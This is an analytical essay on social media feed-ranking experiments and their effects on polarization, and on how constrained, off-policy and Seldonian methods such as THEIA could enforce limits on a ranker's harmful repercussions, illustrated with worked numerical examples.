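A browser extension can only rearrange or supplement what a platform sends, but Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build whole feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which a team led by William Brady used this to give 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and a "diversified extremity" feed reduced the weight of extreme users. The third feed was based on the idea that engagement ranking promotes a few provocative accounts until they look far more typical than they are,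 according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

Before the election, moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one, and after it they were nearly 80% more common. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and judged less accurately what people in it considered acceptable. But they did not post, like or share differently. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed and gave users a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable.

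These are beliefs about other people's hostility, which differ from feeling hostile oneself. It is also unclear how much of the drop in toxicity came from reducing the weight of extreme users. Northwestern University says the feed also lowered the probability of toxic posts, while Kellogg Insight says it made no decisions about content. If the feed did act on toxicity directly, its design guaranteed part of the drop.

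### Time spent and enjoyment

A platform is more likely to accept a limit if respecting it reduces engagement only a little. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reshares, although engagement tended to be higher when feeds were more hostile. The Decoder, covering the version published in *Science* in 2025, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X. The most reasonable reading seems to be a small loss of engagement, which would fit the six-week experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which hiding toxic posts cut time on Facebook by 9%.

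With the five rankers, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and time on Reddit fell by 0.2 minutes (about 11%), but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes (also about 11%). Likes, replies and similar actions on X rose by about a fifth. Stray and colleagues don't know why X differs. They conclude that one cannot assume every platform has already reached the point where it can benefit society only by losing business.

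That conclusion seems right, but the headline figure for X exaggerates the evidence for it. The figure equals the estimate for the two bridging rankers alone. A plain average of the five rankers' separate estimates for X is +0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. X's owners could reasonably reply that some of these rankers would reduce the time users spend on X, and that they can't tell in advance which ones.

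Users reported slightly worse experiences, with a drop of 0.038 SD on a measure that combines four questions about the previous two weeks: whether they had felt a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The statistical evidence for this drop is stronger than for the fall in polarization. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of it. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, writing for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that the rankers needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is simply depressing.

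"Add News", the ranker that reduced polarization the most, also had the worst effect on reported experience. But rankers don't have to make this trade-off. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization almost as much without significantly worsening reported experience, and Bluesky users with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than those with the engagement feed.

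### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Exposure before the last survey | Effect on feelings about political sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Ranked to chronological, on Facebook and Instagram | Part of the election period | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked, on X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, on X | 7 weeks | None detected |
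| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts, on X | 7 days | Other side 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 23% more hostile posts, on X | 7 days | Other side 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankers, on Facebook, X and Reddit | 3 to 4 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The Meta experiments and the later ones look contradictory, but researchers disagree about whether they are. In *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Science Media Centre Spain asked two outside experts about Piccardi and colleagues' results. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo thought they appeared to contradict a study that the platform under investigation had approved. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome thought they helped reconcile the evidence, because changing the ideology of what people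 see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

Quattrociocchi's reading fits better. The independent experiment on X also found that switching the algorithm off had no effect, so Meta's involvement isn't needed to explain Meta's result. Differences between platforms can't be the whole explanation either, because on X itself polarization changed when researchers targeted hostile posts but not when they switched the entire feed. Stray also thinks the most likely reason the Meta experiments found no effect is that they tested different algorithms. His own experiment weakly supports the idea that hostility matters. Promoting constructive posts had a significant effect only when the ranker also demoted toxic ones, but the difference between those two rankers was not itself significant.

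Removing content can evidently have an effect within a week, so the direction of the switch does not explain the difference in results either. Followed accounts may explain why it worked in one case and not the other. A chronological feed still shows every hostile post from the accounts someone follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension moved hostile posts down the feed regardless of who wrote them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

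One week of altered feeds had a larger effect than six months, most likely because participants in the shorter experiment had more exposure to the change. In that experiment, Piccardi and colleagues screened out people whose feeds were less than 5% political and told the rest to use X every day in the browser, where they spent an average of 44 minutes a day. Participants in the longer experiment averaged 8.5 minutes a day across all three sites on the computers where the extension worked. Most social media use happens on phones, where their feeds stayed the same.

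The timing of the survey matters as well. Milli and colleagues questioned Twitter users straight after they had read particular tweets, and found a 0.17 SD cooling towards the other political side. That is several times the effect that months of altered feeds had on the polarization index. Some of the immediate effect probably fades, as anger and sadness did. None of these experiments shows how long a change in attitude would last once the feed went back to normal.

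All of these experiments may also miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. Stray expects one of these rankers to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted it than it did in his experiment, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and authors would have a reason to write differently. Both mechanisms are plausible, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people can't measure either. Members of his team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, partly to put such rankers into real use.

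### Which outcomes could a limit act on?

A limit binds if it rules out a model that the platform would otherwise deploy. For that to happen, the limited outcome must differ noticeably between models, and most of the outcomes in these experiments barely differ.

Suppose a platform used the thermometer gap as its repercussion, and the current average was 40 degrees. If the measured effects carried over, every change in the table would leave the average between about 37 and 43. A threshold of 45 would allow all of them, including the feed with extra hostility, while a threshold of 35 would block all of them, including rankers built to reduce polarization. Only a threshold within two or three degrees of the current average could allow some of the models and block others, and measuring the average that precisely takes thousands of survey responses.

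Support for political violence is an even worse target, although it is the outcome many people would most want to limit. None of the five rankers detectably changed it, so a limit on it would not have measurably affected the choice between them. The same is true of empathy and news knowledge.

The null results on well-being are less conclusive. The experiment in which hiding toxic posts worsened anxiety and depression used standard questionnaires on those symptoms, whereas Stray and colleagues asked more general questions, such as how often people had felt cheerful or relaxed. Whether a limit on well-being binds may depend on which questions are used.

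Political opinions moved more than polarization did, but they are hard to use as a repercussion. The definition requires that smaller values be better, and there is no neutral way to say which views on immigration or Ukraine are worse. A platform could instead limit how far its ranking shifts opinions in either direction, but it would then have to choose what to measure the shift against. That choice matters a lot, since in the experiment on X the same algorithm had an effect of 0.12 SD or almost none depending on which feed people started from.

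The shift in opinion on X seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. A model could therefore meet a limit on the average effect across all users but break a limit on the effect in one group. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test such differences between groups reliably.

The largest effects are on what people see and do on the platform. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% within days, but exposure is a property of the feed rather than a repercussion. Users' own behaviour is closer to a repercussion, though the evidence on it is mixed. People whose extension hid toxic posts wrote less toxic posts, but the engagement feed on Bluesky did not change what people posted, liked or shared.

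The accounts people follow look like the most practical candidate. Platforms already record every follow, so no survey is needed. On X, follows changed within seven weeks, and they continue to shape the feed afterwards. None of these experiments reported results on users' later contact with extremist content, which is the repercussion in Weber and colleagues' running example. The number of extremist accounts a user goes on to follow would be a close measure of it, but it is still unknown whether ranking affects that number as much as it affected follows of conservative accounts.

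## Can the effect be written as an expected constraint on the policy?

It can, provided that someone records the repercussion as a number for each user. The number of extremist accounts that a user goes on to follow would do. Weber and colleagues write the limit as

g(θ) = E[Rπ | c(X, Y)] − τ

and require that g(θ) ≤ 0. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. They determine the policy π, which gives each possible output ŷ a probability π(x, ŷ) for a user with features x. Rπ is a user's repercussion when π makes the prediction, and E[Rπ] is its expected value, or the average over a very large number of users. The threshold τ is the highest average that the limit allows. If τ is 0.40 and a model would lead to an average of 0.44, then g is 0.04 and the model breaks the limit.

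The condition c(X, Y), which is true or false for each user, determines whom the limit covers. It could be "is under 18" or true for everyone. Since c can also depend on the label, a bank could set a limit that covers only applicants who would repay. A platform can impose several limits, each with its own c and τ, and a model has to meet all of them.

The threshold can be a fixed number or the group's average repercussion under the old model. Weber and colleagues used the old averages in their experiments, with a separate threshold for each race or age group. With this choice, a platform doesn't have to decide how much harm is acceptable, but the new model is allowed to do as much harm as the old one did. The old average is also only an estimate. If 440 out of 1,000 users came into contact with extremist content, the true rate could easily be three percentage points higher or lower, so a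 threshold of 0.44 could be off by the same amount. A fixed number avoids both problems, but someone has to justify it, and it may be so loose that every model meets it or so strict that none does.

### Estimating the effect from the old model's records

When a platform decides whether to deploy a new model, it has records only of the repercussions of posts chosen by the old model, called the behaviour model (β). Engineers can run the new model on the same users to see which posts it would have picked, but the recorded repercussions are still those of the posts that β showed. Deploying the new model to measure its repercussions would expose users to the effect that the limit is meant to prevent.

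Weber and colleagues get around this with off-policy evaluation, which estimates what a new policy would cause from data collected under an old one. They count each record more or less heavily depending on how likely the new model is to produce the same output. If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to show a post, each record of that post counts three times. The estimate for one record is

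R̂ = [π(X, Ŷ) / β(X, Ŷ)] · R,

where Ŷ and R are the output and the repercussion under the old model, and the fraction is the importance weight. The expected value of R̂ equals the expected repercussion under the new model. The proof has five lines:

1. E[R̂ | c] = Σ Pr(x, y, ŷ, r | c) · [π(x, ŷ) / β(x, ŷ)] · r. This is the definition of an expected value. The sum runs over every combination of features, label, output and repercussion that can occur under the old model.
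2. = Σ Pr(x, y | c) · Pr(ŷ | x, y) · Pr(r | x, y, ŷ) · [π(x, ŷ) / β(x, ŷ)] · r. The joint probability splits into three steps: a user arrives, the old model produces an output, and a repercussion follows.
3. = Σ Pr(x, y | c) · β(x, ŷ) · Pr(r | x, y, ŷ) · [π(x, ŷ) / β(x, ŷ)] · r. If the output depends only on X, knowing the label doesn't change its probability, which is therefore β(x, ŷ).
4. = Σ Pr(x, y | c) · π(x, ŷ) · Pr(r | x, y, ŷ) · r. The two β terms cancel.
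5. = E[Rπ | c]. This step needs an output to have the same repercussions whichever model produced it. It also needs overlap, meaning that the old model sometimes produced every output that the new one may produce. Without overlap, the sum would miss some of the new model's outputs.

The term Pr(r | x, y, ŷ) describes how a post affects a user. Nobody has to know it, because the recorded repercussions already reflect it.

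For a feed, requiring the output to depend only on X means the platform has to log everything the ranker used. Suppose the ranker also uses the time of day, but the log leaves it out. People who scroll at 3 a.m. might get more heated posts and also be more likely to look for extremist content regardless of the posts. The estimate would then count an effect of the hour as an effect of the posts. Platforms are in a good position to avoid this because they built the ranker and can record its features and probabilities when it makes each choice.

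A heated post must also affect a given user the same way whether the old model or the new one picked it. This assumption is reasonable for a single post but more doubtful for a whole feed, because a new model also changes the surrounding posts and what the user's friends see.

Standard probabilistic classifiers give every output at least some probability, so Weber and colleagues regard overlap as trivially satisfied. But a feed ranker like X's sorts posts by score, so the same inputs always put the same post at the top, and the log contains nothing about what a different choice would have done. To satisfy overlap, the platform would have to randomize some of its choices before collecting the data.

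If overlap fails for some users, the records can't provide an unbiased estimate. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2026) assume the worst possible outcome for those users. If R is either 0 or 1 and overlap fails for 5% of users, this adds at most 0.05 to the estimate, which a platform may be able to tolerate.

### A worked example

Take the heated and calm posts from earlier. R averages 0.5 after the heated post and 0.2 after the calm one, where R = 1 means that the user later interacts with extremist content. The old model shows the heated post with probability 0.8, the new one would show it with probability 0.4, and the threshold is 0.40. The old model's records for 1,000 users might look like this:

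| Post shown | Users | Users with R = 1 | Importance weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | 800 | 400 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 200 |
| Calm | 200 | 40 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 120 |
| Both | 1,000 | 440 | | 320 |

The old model's average repercussion is 440 / 1,000 = 0.44, above the threshold. The estimate for the new model is 320 / 1,000 = 0.32, so g = −0.08 and the new model meets the limit. Because we invented the effects, we can check the estimate directly: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. A platform couldn't do that check, but it could fill in the table, which needs only the records and the two models' probabilities.

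Each contact after a calm post counts six times as much as one after a heated post, so the estimate depends heavily on the 200 users who saw the calm post. If 50 of them, rather than 40, had come into contact with extremist content, the estimate would have been 0.35. If the old model had shown the calm post only 1% of the time, about ten users would have seen it, each with a weight of 60, and one contact more or less would change the estimate by 0.06. The platform therefore needs to know how far off the estimate could be before it approves a model, even if the estimate is below 0.40.

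### What the limit costs in accuracy

So far the limit hasn't reduced accuracy, because every user clicks whichever post they see. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 users would click only the heated post, and that the posts have the same effects on them as on everyone else. If a model shows each user the heated post with probability p, its accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1p and its average repercussion is 0.2 + 0.3p. The old model is then 98% accurate and the new one 94%. But the new model is stricter than a threshold of 0.40 requires. That threshold allows p to be as high as two thirds, which gives an accuracy of 96.7%.

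These models lose accuracy because they treat all users alike. If the features identify the 100 users who click only heated posts, a model can always show them the heated post and show it to the other 900 with probability 0.62. It is then 100% accurate and still meets the limit. The limit would reduce accuracy only if τ were below 0.23.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, trace the general rule for maximizing a benefit under an average limit to a 1933 result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. Here, the rule ranks people by the extra accuracy from showing them the heated post, divided by the rise in their expected repercussion. The post is then shown to people in that order until the limit on average repercussion is reached.

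The experiments by Weber and colleagues also suggest a modest loss of accuracy. In one, a classifier predicted whether young people leaving foster care would have a full-time job. Its accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% in the hardest settings, where predictions had little influence on the repercussions. But the repercussions came from a formula, so the result is little evidence of how much accuracy would fall on a real feed.

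### Limiting the model's decisions instead

A simpler option is to limit what the model does and leave the consequences out of the formula. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, call such limits rate constraints. They have the form

Σ [aₖ · p⁺(Dₖ) + bₖ · p⁻(Dₖ)] ≤ κ,

where p⁺(Dₖ) and p⁻(Dₖ) are the shares of a dataset Dₖ that the classifier labels positive and negative, and the engineer chooses the numbers aₖ, bₖ and κ. With one dataset, a = 1 and b = 0, this is just a cap on the share of positive decisions, such as "at most two thirds of users get the heated post".

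The same form covers many other goals. An engineer can limit churn (the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces the old one) or require that each group gets positive decisions at least as often as before. Cotter and colleagues also describe a remedy for clickbait. A classifier learns from a large set of clicks on news articles, but it must be right on, say, 70% of a small set labelled by experts, who mark catchy headlines as negatives.

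Engineers can check a cap on heated posts or a churn limit as soon as they have trained the model, without labels, a record of repercussions or overlap. In the worked example, capping the share of heated posts at two thirds has the same effect as setting τ to 0.40.

This equivalence holds only while the effects stay at 0.5 and 0.2. If heated posts became more harmful, so that 70% of users who saw one later interacted with extremist content, a model at the cap would still comply, but its average repercussion would be 0.53. The experiment in which hiding toxic posts increased anxiety and depression suggests that a cap can even make things worse.

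Churn limits are less sensitive to which posts are harmful, because they restrict every change. If switching a user from one post to another can add at most 0.3 to the expected repercussion, a model that changes 5% of decisions can raise the average by at most 0.015. A churn limit is therefore a sensible stopgap when repercussions take months to appear, although it slows improvements as much as harm.

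### Adding a penalty to the objective

Engineers often use a penalty where they could have used a limit. They train the model to maximize

accuracy − λ · E[Rπ],

where λ is a fixed weight. The negative terms for mutes, blocks and reports in X's ranking formula work in a similar way. They set an exchange rate between predicted reports and predicted likes, but no maximum for reports.

In the example with 100 users who click only the heated post, the objective is (0.1 − 0.3λ) · p plus a constant. If λ is below one third, the best choice is p = 1, which gives an average repercussion of 0.5 and breaks the limit. If λ is above one third, the best choice is p = 0, which meets the limit easily but lowers accuracy to 90%. If λ is exactly one third, every p gives the same objective value. So no value of λ singles out p = ⅔, the most accurate of these models that meets the limit.

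Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a curved example in which only the two extremes ever score best, so even the tie doesn't help. They recommend constraints for any requirement that is not negotiable, partly because finding a good λ can take many training runs. In one example, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven runs, while a constrained method needed one. They are also concerned about accountability, because raising τ from 0.40 to 0.45 openly relaxes the limit, but lowering λ can pass for routine tuning. For platforms in particular, that seems to me the strongest argument, since outsiders can check a stated maximum but can't easily tell what a weight of 0.3 permits.

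A common way to enforce a limit during training is to raise λ while the average is above τ and lower it while the average is below. Cotter and colleagues warn that with models such as neural networks, this may never converge. In the example, λ could keep crossing one third while the model flips between always and never showing the heated post. They propose keeping several models and picking one at random for each case. With m limits, m + 1 models are enough. The example needs only two, one that always shows the heated post, used two thirds of the time, and one that never shows it. This randomness also gives the platform overlap for the next evaluation.

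Penalties do have one advantage over limits, because a limit provides no reason to reduce harm further once a model meets it. If every user clicks either post, all values of p up to two thirds are equally accurate and equally acceptable under the limit, whereas even a tiny penalty would make p = 0 the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and a platform can combine a firm limit with a small penalty.

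### What an average can hide

Suppose the heated post affects the 100 users who click only on it more than it affects others, so that 90% of them interact with extremist content after seeing it. A model could still show the post to all of them and to 48% of everyone else, with 100% accuracy and an average repercussion just under 0.40. The budget rule leads to this result because the post improves accuracy only when shown to these users.

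Something similar may happen on real platforms. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) describes internal research in which teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw more than three times as much content related to eating disorders as other teenagers. Meta's researchers stressed that this didn't prove Instagram made them feel worse. But if it did, an average over all users could easily miss the harm.

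The original formula can handle this with a separate limit where c is true only for the vulnerable group. But the platform has to know who belongs to the group and have enough records from its members. If 5% of the 1,000 users in the worked example belonged to such a group, only about ten of them would have seen the calm post. Even without a limit, evaluators can look at more than the average. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) argue that evaluators should report how well a system serves people and how this varies between and within groups.

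A platform may also want to limit the gap between two groups, A and B. Weber and colleagues write this as

|E[Rπ | A] − E[Rπ | B]| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable gap. This requires estimates for both groups, so the errors in both matter. It also allows levelling down. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.3, a model can close the gap by raising the lower one to 0.5. A gap limit is therefore best used alongside a maximum for each group.

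Sometimes the aim is only to avoid widening an existing gap. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the changes individuals experience under a new policy should have the same distribution in every group. Nobody can observe the same person under both policies, so the paper can only calculate bounds, and even those assume that outcomes are normally distributed. A platform that is satisfied with equal average changes can avoid this problem by estimating each group's average under both models and subtracting.

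Group limits protect only the groups that someone thought of in advance, but a limit on the tail of the distribution doesn't require a list of groups. Suppose that in one feed, 320 of 1,000 users each have one later interaction with extremist content. In another feed of the same size, four users have 80 each and everyone else has none. The average is 0.32 in both. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average among the worst-affected users. For the worst 1%, it is 1 in the first feed and 32 in the second. Weber and colleagues mention that their method could also limit the median, but that wouldn't help here because the median is 0 in both feeds.

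Importance weights can estimate the tail too. For any number t, the estimated share of users with a repercussion of t or less is the sum of the weights of the records with R ≤ t, divided by the total number of records. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* how to estimate the whole distribution this way and then calculate CVaR, the variance and other measures from it.

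Wan and colleagues extended this from evaluating policies to choosing them. They concluded that such measures are statistically no harder to use than the average, which is right about how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate but misleading about how much data a platform needs. By their bounds, an error of one percentage point in the estimated distribution can shift the average by at most 1% of the largest possible repercussion, but it can shift the CVaR of the worst 1% by 100% of it. A tail limit therefore needs a known maximum for R and much more data. It adds nothing if R can only be 0 or 1, because the average then determines the tail.

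### Limits on harm to individuals

Someone in the worst 1% may have been looking for extremist content for years, whatever the feed showed them. A new model may also lower the average while making some users worse off than they would have been. Averages and tails can't show whether the model made a particular user worse off, because both describe outcomes under one policy at a time.

In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) apply the principle that an intervention should not leave a person worse off than they would have been without it. They compare a policy that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms nobody. The first has the better average, but the no-harm criterion rules it out. They also point out that a recommender trained to maximize purchases after an advertisement ignores people whom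 the advertisement deters from buying.

Nobody can see what the same user would have done after a different post. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) describes an experiment in which half the users shown the old version of a product click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. He proves that, except in special cases, even unlimited data can't show which happened, and he derives the narrowest possible bounds.

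Suppose a platform switches everyone from the heated post to the calm one, which lowers the average repercussion from 0.5 to 0.2. The switch harms users who would have stayed away from extremist content after the heated post but go on to it after the calm one. Only 20% of users go on to it after the calm post, so the switch harms between 0% and 20% of users. Switching everyone in the opposite direction would harm between 30% and 50%. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, but better features might, because one can calculate the bounds separately for each type of user and then average them.

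Assumptions can also narrow the ranges. Li and colleagues assume that people who do well under one option are at least as likely as everyone else to do well under the second. The upper bound is then the product of the two shares, 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The assumption is plausible for a feed, since some people are more drawn to extremist content than others whatever the feed shows them, but the data can't confirm it.

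*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) turns the idea into an enforceable cap on the expected share of people harmed. For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that the intervention would do harm, and it intervenes only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. With a cap of 5%, the expected number of people harmed is at most 50 in 1,000. The full guarantee requires a randomized experiment and an outcome with only two values.

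A cap like this can block beneficial changes because it has to hold in the worst case. If the platform has no features that distinguish its users, switching them to the calm post could harm up to 20% of those it switches, though it may harm none. A 5% cap would therefore let the platform switch only a quarter of them. Among 1,000 users who would otherwise see the heated post, switching everyone would mean 300 fewer users in contact with extremist content, but switching a quarter would mean only 75 fewer.

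*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different objection, which matters whenever there are more than two options. In its invented example, doctors can treat latent tuberculosis with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or nothing. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with nothing, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with nothing than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. Ranking treatments by expected value can't produce such a cycle. If the six possible outcomes in the example are scored from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5.

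Platforms replace their rankers often, so they could run into the same problem. If each new model only had to avoid harming more users than it helped compared with the previous one, a series of acceptable updates could leave most users worse off than at the start. Comparing every model with one fixed feed, such as a chronological one, would prevent this, but the platform would have to keep collecting data on that feed. Limits on expected repercussions don't have this weakness, because if no update raises the average, it can't end up higher than it started. For a feed, it therefore makes sense to set the binding limits on averages, including separate ones for vulnerable groups, and to use the bounds on individual harm as a warning sign.

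## How can a model be chosen that meets the limit with high confidence?

In the worked example, the new model's estimate of 0.32 came from a sample of 1,000 records, so the true average could still be above the threshold of 0.40. This is more likely if engineers also used those records to find the model. Among thousands of candidates, some look safe only by chance in the sample, and a search for the most accurate model that seems to meet the limit will tend to pick one of these. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the selection itself favours estimates that understate the risk.

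Weber and colleagues' algorithm, THEIA, uses one part of the records to search for a model and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't give enough confidence that the model meets the limit, THEIA returns "No Solution Found".

It belongs to a family of algorithms that Thomas et al. (2019) introduced in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* and named Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon, according to a news release from UMass Amherst. Thomas et al. require the algorithm's designer to prove that it will rarely return a model that behaves undesirably, and the user decides what counts as undesirable. Engineers usually specify the properties they want a model to have and leave the algorithm to pursue them. When the team used three standard algorithms to predict the grades of 43,303 students, the average errors differed between men and women, according to an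 overview from UMass Amherst. A user could define a difference above a certain size as undesirable.

### THEIA step by step

THEIA's inputs include the old model's records, the threshold τ and a failure probability δ, which is the largest acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. THEIA then works in four steps.

1. **Split the records.** Weber and colleagues used 60% for the search and 40% for the test. With 1,000 records, that is 600 and 400.
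2. **Search for a candidate.** For each model it considers, THEIA uses the search records to predict whether the model would pass the test. If so, the model's cost is its error rate. If not, its cost is the highest error rate of any model plus a penalty that grows with the distance from the limit. A model that seems likely to fail therefore costs more than any that seems likely to pass, but the search can still tell which direction leads towards the limit.
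3. **Test the candidate.** THEIA takes the single model with the lowest cost and uses the test records to calculate an upper bound on its average repercussion.
4. **Return a result.** If the bound is at or below τ, THEIA returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Weber and colleagues offer two ways to calculate the bound. Let Z be a record's weighted outcome, meaning its repercussion multiplied by its importance weight. Z̄ is the average of Z over m test records. Hoeffding's inequality gives

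U = Z̄ + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where a and b are the smallest and largest values that Z can take. Student's t gives

U = Z̄ + t · σ / √m,

where σ is the standard deviation of Z in the test records and t is a multiplier of about 1.65 when δ is 0.05 and m is large.

In the worked example, Z is 0 for users who had no later contact with extremist content, 0.5 for those who had contact after a heated post and 3 for those who had contact after a calm one. Its mean is 0.32 and its standard deviation is 0.60. If the 400 test records have exactly this mean and standard deviation, Hoeffding's bound is 0.50, so THEIA returns "No Solution Found". The t bound on the same records is 0.37, so THEIA returns the model.

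During the search, THEIA doubles the margin it adds to the average. Weber and colleagues do this because comparing many models on the same records makes the search overconfident. The factor of two comes from earlier Seldonian algorithms, and they say it rests on experience. Roughly speaking, without the doubling the search could settle on a model whose bound is expected to land exactly on the limit, and such a model would fail the test about half the time. With the doubled margin and δ = 0.05, the model should pass about 95% of the time, provided the search records describe it accurately.

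To meet the limit with high confidence, the search has to choose a stricter model than the limit itself requires. The table uses the version of the example in which 10% of users click only the heated post, so accuracy rises with the share of users who see that post. It shows which model the search would choose with the t bound if the records matched the true averages.

| Search / test records | Users shown the heated post | Average repercussion | Accuracy |
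|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 400 | 29% | 0.29 | 92.9% |
| 6,000 / 4,000 | 58% | 0.37 | 95.8% |
| 60,000 / 40,000 | 64% | 0.39 | 96.4% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 0.40 | 96.7% |

With few records, most of the lost accuracy comes from uncertainty about the model's effects. A platform can recover that part by collecting more data, without relaxing the limit.

### What the guarantee means

The guarantee is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

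where a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns when it receives the dataset D, and g is the model's expected repercussion minus τ. If a platform repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh records and δ = 0.05, at most 5% of the repetitions would end with a model that breaks the limit.

THEIA can return a bad model only if the model's true average is above τ while the bound is at or below τ. The bound would then have to be lower than the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. This probability holds no matter how many models the search tried or how badly it overfitted the search records, because THEIA chooses one candidate before it uses the test records.

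An engineer can easily undo this protection by changing a setting after a failed test and testing another model on the same 400 records. The second model then depends partly on the test records, so the proof no longer applies. Using fresh test records for every attempt would not be enough if the engineer kept going until a model passed. With 14 attempts, each with a 5% chance of approving a bad model, the chance of approving at least one is 51%.

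The same issue arises for algorithms that test a list of models. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an algorithm that calculates bounds for every policy on a list, keeps those that satisfy all the constraints and returns the one with the highest estimated return, or no solution if none qualifies. This is convenient when the list is short. But if the list contains 20 bad policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be 64% if the tests are independent, and higher if they aren't. To keep the overall chance at 5%, one would have to divide δ by the number of policies.

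THEIA's 95% guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as meeting the limit, so fewer than 95% of the models it returns may meet the limit. If every candidate broke the limit, THEIA could return a model in 5% of repetitions and still satisfy the guarantee, even though all of those models would break the limit.

When THEIA returns "No Solution Found", the platform still has to show its users something, usually whatever the old model picks. In the worked example, the old model's average is 0.44, which breaks the limit. A platform that wants to meet the limit therefore needs a fallback that it already knows to be acceptable.

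Prinster and colleagues build such a fallback into their method. They start from a policy known to be safe and a better-performing but untested policy, and they cap how much more likely any output can be under the deployed policy than under the safe one. The method starts with a low cap, which keeps the deployed policy close to the safe one, and raises it as long as the estimated risk, corrected for the limited data, stays within the limit. The platform therefore always has a policy to deploy. However, the method controls the expected loss averaged over possible datasets, which is a weaker guarantee than THEIA's. For example, a procedure would meet an expected limit of 0.40 if it returned a model with an average loss of 0.30 half the time and one with an average loss of 0.50 the other half, even though half of its models exceed the limit.

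Weber and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 paper on ELF that an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy THEIA's guarantee. They therefore also proved that if some model meets the limit with room to spare, the probability that the algorithm returns a model that meets it approaches 1 as the number of records grows. They call this property consistency. The main assumptions are that similar models have similar costs and that a model's measured error rate approaches its true error rate.

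Consistency is a fairly weak guarantee because it doesn't specify how many records a platform needs before it can expect a result, or ensure that the returned model is the most accurate one available. The proof also assumes that the search finds the model that minimizes the objective function. But Weber and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a model and keeps those that help, and this kind of search can miss the best model.

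### How many records the test needs

The new model in the worked example is 0.08 below the limit, so the margin has to shrink to 0.08 for the bound to fall to 0.40 on average. With δ = 0.05, that takes about 2,100 test records with Hoeffding's inequality and about 150 with Student's t. At those sizes, either test would pass only about half the time, since the test average is as likely to be above the true value as below it. For a 90% chance of passing, the platform would need about 3,100 records with Hoeffding's inequality and about 480 with Student's t.

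Some of this difficulty comes from using the old model's data. The importance weights are 0.5 for the 80% of users who saw the heated post and 3 for the 20% who saw the calm one, so the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of records by this average to get the effective sample size, so the 400 test records are about as informative as 200 records collected under the new model.

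The rule is only approximate because it ignores the outcomes. With records from the new model itself, the t bound would require about 90 records instead of 150, a reduction of 40% rather than half. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 230 instead of 2,100. This reduction is much larger because the number of records Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of the range of possible outcomes, which is 0 to 1 without weights and 0 to 3 with them.

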